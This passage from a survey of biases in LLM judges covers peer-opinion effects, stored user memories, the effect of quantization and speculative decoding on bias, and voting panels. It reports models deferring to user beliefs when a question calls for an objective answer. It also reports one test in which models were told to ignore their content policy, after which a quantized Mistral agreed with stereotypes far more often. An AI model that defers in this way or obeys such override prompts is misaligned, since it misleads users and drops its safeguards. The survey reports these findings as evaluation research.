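The judges reacted in opposite directions. On questions about common misconceptions, γ was +0.64 for Mistral 7B and near zero for Qwen2.5-7B. It was negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave higher ratings when the peers were wrong. Perhaps these judges compared the answer with the peers' opinions, so a decent answer looked better beside six bad ones. This can't be confirmed from the statistical model, which has no variable for whether the answer agreed with the peers.

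The newer GPT-5.4-mini reacted in the same direction as GPT-4o, so these results give no sign that a later generation is unaffected by irrelevant opinions. The two estimates come from separate models, so their sizes aren't comparable. Averaging several judges' ratings could hide the problem, because opposite reactions would cancel out even though individual ratings still changed.

Actual evidence had a more predictable effect. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the four open judges gave right answers an average score of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, about twice as far apart.

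### Stored memories of the user

Many chat assistants keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the situations where such notes do the most damage. They tested 18 models with 4 to 16 notes each, about ten on average.

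The table shows failure rates for some of the models. "Intrusion" means an irrelevant note influenced the reply, and "deference" means a belief or trait in the notes swayed the reply when the question called for an objective answer. The last column shows how often the model failed to make full use of a note it needed.

| Model | Intrusion | Deference | Useful note not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
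| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0% | 99.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

The median failure rate was 53% for intrusion and about 97% for deference. The researchers used an automatic search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if even one of three replies was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. But the notes were clearly responsible for much of the intrusion, which became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers swapped them for notes from other test cases.

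Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably prevented intrusion. It was about as common in Llama 3.3 70B as in Llama 3.1 8B, and more common in the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS than in the 20-billion one. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did worse than the ordinary version, while Kimi K2's reasoning version did better, at 49.5% against 61.5% for the ordinary one. GPT-4o's low intrusion rate isn't very impressive, because it also ignored notes it should have used.

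Removing notes before the model sees them has the same drawback. One filter passed on only notes whose wording was similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, it cut average intrusion from 50% to 0% and deference from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use a needed note from 20% to 97%. A second filter had another model choose the relevant notes. This lowered intrusion to 31% but barely affected deference.

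Pulipaka and colleagues tested chat replies, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with formal verdicts. But the situation is similar when a manager asks an assistant to assess applicants and the notes include the manager's opinions about what makes a good employee.

### Prejudice in long files

There seems to be no published study that varies only context length and measures prejudice in the verdict, so it is still an open question whether a model treats social groups more equally when it has more to read.

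*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varies the place, year, writing style and supposed observer in a test of stereotypes. Changing the year affected the results consistently across 13 models, while style and observer affected only some models. In a smaller test with four models, such details also changed recommendations in invented hiring and lending cases. A few words of background can therefore change how strongly a model relies on a stereotype, and a long file contains many such details.

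Two results from earlier sections suggest opposite answers about whether longer contexts make models fairer in hiring. On BBQ, models showed much weaker bias when the text contained the evidence they needed. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to a short hiring prompt, gaps between groups appeared. Both changes made the prompt longer, but in each case what was added explains the result better than the extra length does.

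The length of a model's own reasoning is also a poor guide to whether it answers correctly. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* found only weak negative correlations between the two on BBQ in an 8-billion-parameter model, −0.16 for ambiguous questions and −0.23 for clear ones.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take one set of applications, add neutral material until each fills 5%, 50% or 95% of the context window, and change only the applicant's name. If the counterfactual flip rate rose with length, after subtracting the flips that neutral wording changes cause, longer files would be making the judge less fair.

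## Faster inference: side effects on bias, and the value of repeated judgements

Making a model faster does not change its bias if its answers stay the same. But some methods of speeding up a model also change its answers, and a faster model lets a user collect more verdicts on the same case for the same money.

The simplest way to gain speed is to use a smaller model, but small judges such as GPT-4o-mini changed their verdicts far more often than large ones when two answers swapped places. Other methods keep the same model and make it run faster.

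### Compressing a model

Each parameter in a model usually takes up 16 bits of memory. Quantization rounds the parameters to 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so if these are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Eight bits allow 256 values, and the same parameter changes by less than 0.004. The computer reads the parameters from memory for each token it generates, so using fewer bits can save time. Some software also quantizes the cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text so far. Pruning sets some of the parameters to zero, often half of them.

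*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, broad test of five ways to speed up inference, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and six measures of bias. One measure covers 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people from 135 combinations of age, gender and race. The score is the gap between the highest and lowest group probabilities of "yes", averaged over the decisions.

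| Model | Original | AWQ (4-bit) | Plain 4-bit | Plain 8-bit | 4-bit cache | Structured pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 | – | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

AWQ, which adapts its rounding to typical inputs, more than doubled the gap in two models and hardly changed it in the third. Plain 4-bit rounding reduced the gap in Llama 2. Structured pruning, which removes parameters in a regular pattern that suits the hardware, had the best results in the table, but the pruned models often failed to follow instructions or repeated themselves. The share of words not in a dictionary rose from 11% to 25% in Llama 3.1's text. A model may treat everyone alike because it can no longer process the question.

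The largest change was in how often Mistral agreed with stereotyped statements after being told to ignore its content policy. At temperature zero, AWQ raised the rate from 21% to 94%. In Llama 3.1, the same method lowered it from 10% to zero. These models are now old, but later work also finds that one method can have opposite effects on two models.

General accuracy is a poor indicator of such changes. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025), 4-bit AWQ slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions, from 63.1% to 64.8%, but its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions also rose, from 3.8 to 7.0 (the maximum is 100). At 3 bits the bias score reached 13.0, but accuracy also fell sharply, to 42.6%. Qwen2.5-14B's bias score was 2.2 both before and after 3-bit quantization.

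The same study shows that a damaged model can look fairer. On one test, Llama 3.1 assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite in 73.4% of pairs before quantization and 66.7% at 3 bits, where 50% would be neutral. The model had become worse at telling sentences apart in general, so the shift towards 50% is weak evidence of less bias.

### What an unchanged average can hide

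Quantizing a model can change many of its individual answers while its average bias score on a benchmark stays the same. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with five quantized versions of each. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased on tests where the overall score did not change significantly.

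Most of the switches came from answers the model had been unsure about. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain responses changed, while on most tests fewer than 2% of confident ones did. If a model gives one option a 51% probability, a small rounding error can reverse its choice. Answer order and earlier verdicts also mattered most when the judge had no clear preference.

The BBQ figure probably overstates what a user would see. Hua and colleagues counted the option whose words had the highest average probability as the model's answer, rather than letting the model write one. By that method, the models gave "unknown" almost no probability. The typical uncertainty score was about 0.63, the score for splitting all the probability evenly between two of three options. Many of the answers were therefore close to a coin toss between two people, and a model that could write "unknown" might have avoided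 the choice.

Eight-bit quantization significantly changed about 2% of the bias measures, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones. Effects also differed between groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses fell by 10.3% for questions about short people and rose by 7% for questions about men. The paper gives a wider range for a single model, from −14.1% to +18.6%, but in its detailed results, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-14B and the second is for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

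*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) modifies the rounding procedure in GPTQ, a standard 4-bit method, to limit stereotyping. In an OPT model, it reduced the bias score on clear BBQ questions from GPTQ's 10.89 to 4.23 for nationality, and from 5.90 to 1.68 for religion. The score rose for disability and race, so even a method designed for fairness needs to be checked for each group.

### Less bias, or more abstention?

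Quantized models may also give fewer biased answers because they answer less often. Paxton and colleagues checked for this in their BBQ study of ten small models, making five quantized versions of each. Of the 50 versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original models, but 20 of those 26 also abstained more often when they should have answered.

The most extreme case was SmolLM2 1.7B, with both its parameters and its intermediate results at 8 bits. Its accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%, while biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points. Wrong abstentions rose by 16.0 points and correct ones by 11.3. Since accuracy was almost flat, correct answers that named a person must have fallen by nearly 12 points. In one example, the text describes a truck driver with an exclusive credit card. The original model named the other driver, and the quantized one answered that the text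 did not say. The second answer is less offensive but equally wrong, and it doesn't help an employer who needs a decision.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Bias changed in the same direction under all five prompts for only 14 of the 50 versions. If the directions were random, about three versions would do so by chance, which suggests that some of the effects are real. For the other 36, a study with a single prompt could have found either more bias or less, depending on the prompt.

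Four-bit rounding lowered accuracy in all ten models, by 4.5 points in Gemma 3 1B but only 0.3 in Gemma 3 12B. Larger models in these families mostly lost less accuracy, but whether bias rose or fell showed no such pattern with size. Rounding Qwen3 1.7B to 4 bits raised its rate of biased answers by 3.2 points and made it wrongly abstain less often, while SmolLM2 changed in the opposite direction on both measures.

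### Measuring speed and bias together

Researchers who study compression often assume that it makes models faster, and Kirsten and colleagues did not time their models. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, recorded running time and bias in the same runs. They also tested batching, or processing several prompts at once. The table gives results for two models on 2,000 BBQ questions. The bias scores come from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which rated the bias in each model's written reasoning from 1 to 100.

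| Setting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: minutes | Accuracy | Bias | Qwen3-VL-30B: minutes | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one prompt at a time | 53.2 | 88.90% | 5.64 | 100.0 | 87.20% | 6.50 |
| Larger batches | 12.0 | 88.70% | 5.61 | 23.2 | 87.15% | 6.47 |
| 8-bit | 436.5 | 88.75% | 5.59 | 366.1 | 87.30% | 6.66 |
| 4-bit | 56.8 | 84.45% | 6.69 | 127.1 | 83.00% | 7.34 |

Larger batches made both models more than four times as fast and left bias almost unchanged. Four-bit quantization raised bias and saved no time. The 8-bit versions preserved the answers but ran several times slower than the originals, perhaps because the software spends time converting the compressed numbers. All the runs used one type of processor and one quantization library, so other systems may well gain speed from quantization. In this experiment, though, faster settings were not systematically more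 or less biased.

The damage from 4-bit quantization was uneven. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.1 points of accuracy on ambiguous questions and none on clear ones, so it more often named people without evidence. Gemma 4 12B's bias score fell from 2.84 to 2.24, but its accuracy on clear questions fell by 14.4 points. SmolLM2 also had a lower bias score and more failures on clear questions.

### Speculative decoding

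Speculative decoding, a common technique, speeds up a model without changing its verdicts. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which can take about as long as generating one token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports making an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast.

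The checking rule keeps the small model's opinions out of the result. Let p be the probability that the large model gives a token and q the probability that the small one gives it. The large model accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p/q)

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

Suppose the next token is a verdict. The large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the small model gives each 0.5. Half the time the small model drafts "yes", and the large model always accepts it because 0.7/0.5 is more than 1. The other half of the time the draft is "no", which the large model accepts with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. So the output is "no" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The draft "no" is rejected with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the replacement is always "yes",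 the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. The total for "yes" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as if the large model had run alone.

This works however prejudiced the small model is, because accepted drafts give each token a probability of min(p, q) and replacements add the rest of p. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole sequences, so it also covers a verdict that follows a long chain of reasoning. A poor draft model only slows generation. If the example's 80% acceptance rate held at every position, drafting five tokens at a time would yield an average of 3.7 tokens per pass of the large model.

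*The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) is about unequal waiting times, so it does not contradict this. When a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters drafted for one with 3 billion on maths problems in several languages, the acceptance rate differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese gained the least speed. That is a real inequality for people who pay for or wait on the service, but the quality of the larger model's answers in Japanese is unchanged.

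The guarantee disappears if the system relaxes the rule to accept more drafts. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes several such "lossy" methods and notes that researchers still understand their trade-offs poorly. A theorem in *DIVERSED* (2026) shows that once the exact rule no longer applies, fewer rejections necessarily mean a larger departure from the large model's probabilities. *Hibana* (2026), a system from November 2026, uses

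min(1, eˢ × p/q)

where s = 0 is the exact rule. At s = 0.5 it accepted 26% to 43% more tokens per step, with no clear loss of accuracy.

In the example above, s = 0.5 would raise the chance of accepting a drafted "no" from 60% to 99%. The final probability of "yes" would fall from 70% to about 51%, almost the small model's figure. Hibana limits this shift by relaxing the rule only for tokens that the large model also ranks highly, but in a close yes-or-no verdict both answers may qualify. If the small model is more prejudiced than the large one, some of that prejudice could affect the verdict. No published study seems to have measured this, and the quantization results show that stable accuracy would not rule it out.

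### What repetition can remove

A user can spend the time saved on asking again. Suppose a judge scores an essay between 0 and 1, and its score differs from the essay's true quality by a constant bias b plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the user averages n independent runs, the expected squared error is

error = b² + σ²/n

With a bias of 0.05 and noise of 0.2, this gives:

| Runs | Part due to bias | Part due to noise | Total error |
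|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 64 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0031 |

Sixteen runs remove most of the error because most of it was noise. The next 48 runs reduce the error only slightly, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.0025.

Majority voting between two answers can even strengthen a bias. The judge in the earlier equation for answer order picks the first of two equally good answers 69% of the time. If it votes five times with the order fixed, the first answer wins the majority 82% of the time, and with 25 votes, about 98%. This happens because the second answer wins single votes only through random variation, which matters less as the number of votes grows.

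Repeated votes also help less than expected because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote several times on each LLMBar pair. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 judges scored 0.94 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 means errors in different runs are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. MiniMax's models scored about 0.7, so voting can correct slightly more of their mistakes.

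### Changing the prompt between runs

Repeating a judgement can remove a bias, but only if the runs differ in a way that cancels it. Suppose the 0.05 bias comes only from answer order, raising a score in one order and lowering it equally in the other. Averaging eight runs in each order would cancel the bias and leave an error of 0.0025. That is half the error of 16 runs in one order, which would cost the same. Swapping the order is still worthwhile with capable judges. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

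Judging the answers in both orders cancels position bias exactly only if the bias is equally strong in each order. It does not reduce any bias that depends on the answers themselves, so a judge that favours headings and bold type will favour them in either position.

Judging each case in a fresh conversation keeps earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, but it costs more because the model rereads the instructions each time. Cheaper inference would reduce that expense. It would also let an employer submit each application under several names and average the scores, which would reduce the effect of the name but not of other clues to the applicant's identity.

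All these methods work only if someone knows which feature to vary. Swapping names does not correct a bias against a dialect, and nobody will rewrite the text to cancel that bias unless they suspect it exists.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models might cancel biases that its user has not identified, provided the models err in different directions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different they are. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then computed

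effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
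|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a user without the correct labels would not know which judge is best. Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings of sentences that people disagreed about. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

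Models from different developers also tended to make the same errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that such agreement can reflect a shared bias, because judges often base their scores on the same surface features. In their study, three leading judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Merely giving the judges the same structure of criteria accounted for 62% of their total agreement.

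For a panel, b in the error formula is the average of the members' biases, and n is the number of effective votes. Some of the biases in earlier sections would largely cancel, but others would not. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred markdown, so a vote among them would favour it too. Recent conversational models that favour women in hiring would also carry that preference into a joint decision. Self-preference would roughly balance out if eight models both wrote and judged the answers, because each answer would get one favourable vote from its own author. A ninth model whose answers were judged by the panel, but which had no vote, would lack that advantage.

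Letting judges debate each other takes even more computation. In experiments by Yang, Hou and Yang, Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 debated for up to three rounds, and their joint verdicts were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone. The software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened, so the benefit of the debate itself is uncertain.

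### When most judges make the same mistake

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a shared bias. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

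High overall accuracy hid this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in these estimates was 17.6 percentage points with the worst single judge and 14.8 with the majority vote. Missing votes caused much of the majority vote's error, which fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of them. Letting any four judges veto a piece of feedback reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

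The best method corrected for the leniency directly. If g is the true share of valid feedback, then

share judged valid = g × (share of valid feedback accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid feedback accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If 90% of a model's feedback is valid, the judge will approve 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 93.9%. More votes from similar judges would give the same inflated figure. But someone who knows the two acceptance rates can calculate the true share of valid feedback from the judge's approval rate. Jain and colleagues estimated the acceptance rates from five models' expert-labelled feedback, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

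This correction fixes the estimate for a whole set of verdicts but doesn't identify which pieces of feedback the judge wrongly approved. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which would be false if the judge favoured its own output. And it depends on human labels, which cost far more than extra runs. Labelling the feedback from five of the six models took about 200 hours of work. In hiring, comparable labels would have to record which applicants deserved the job. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute because they may contain the bias the employer wants to remove.
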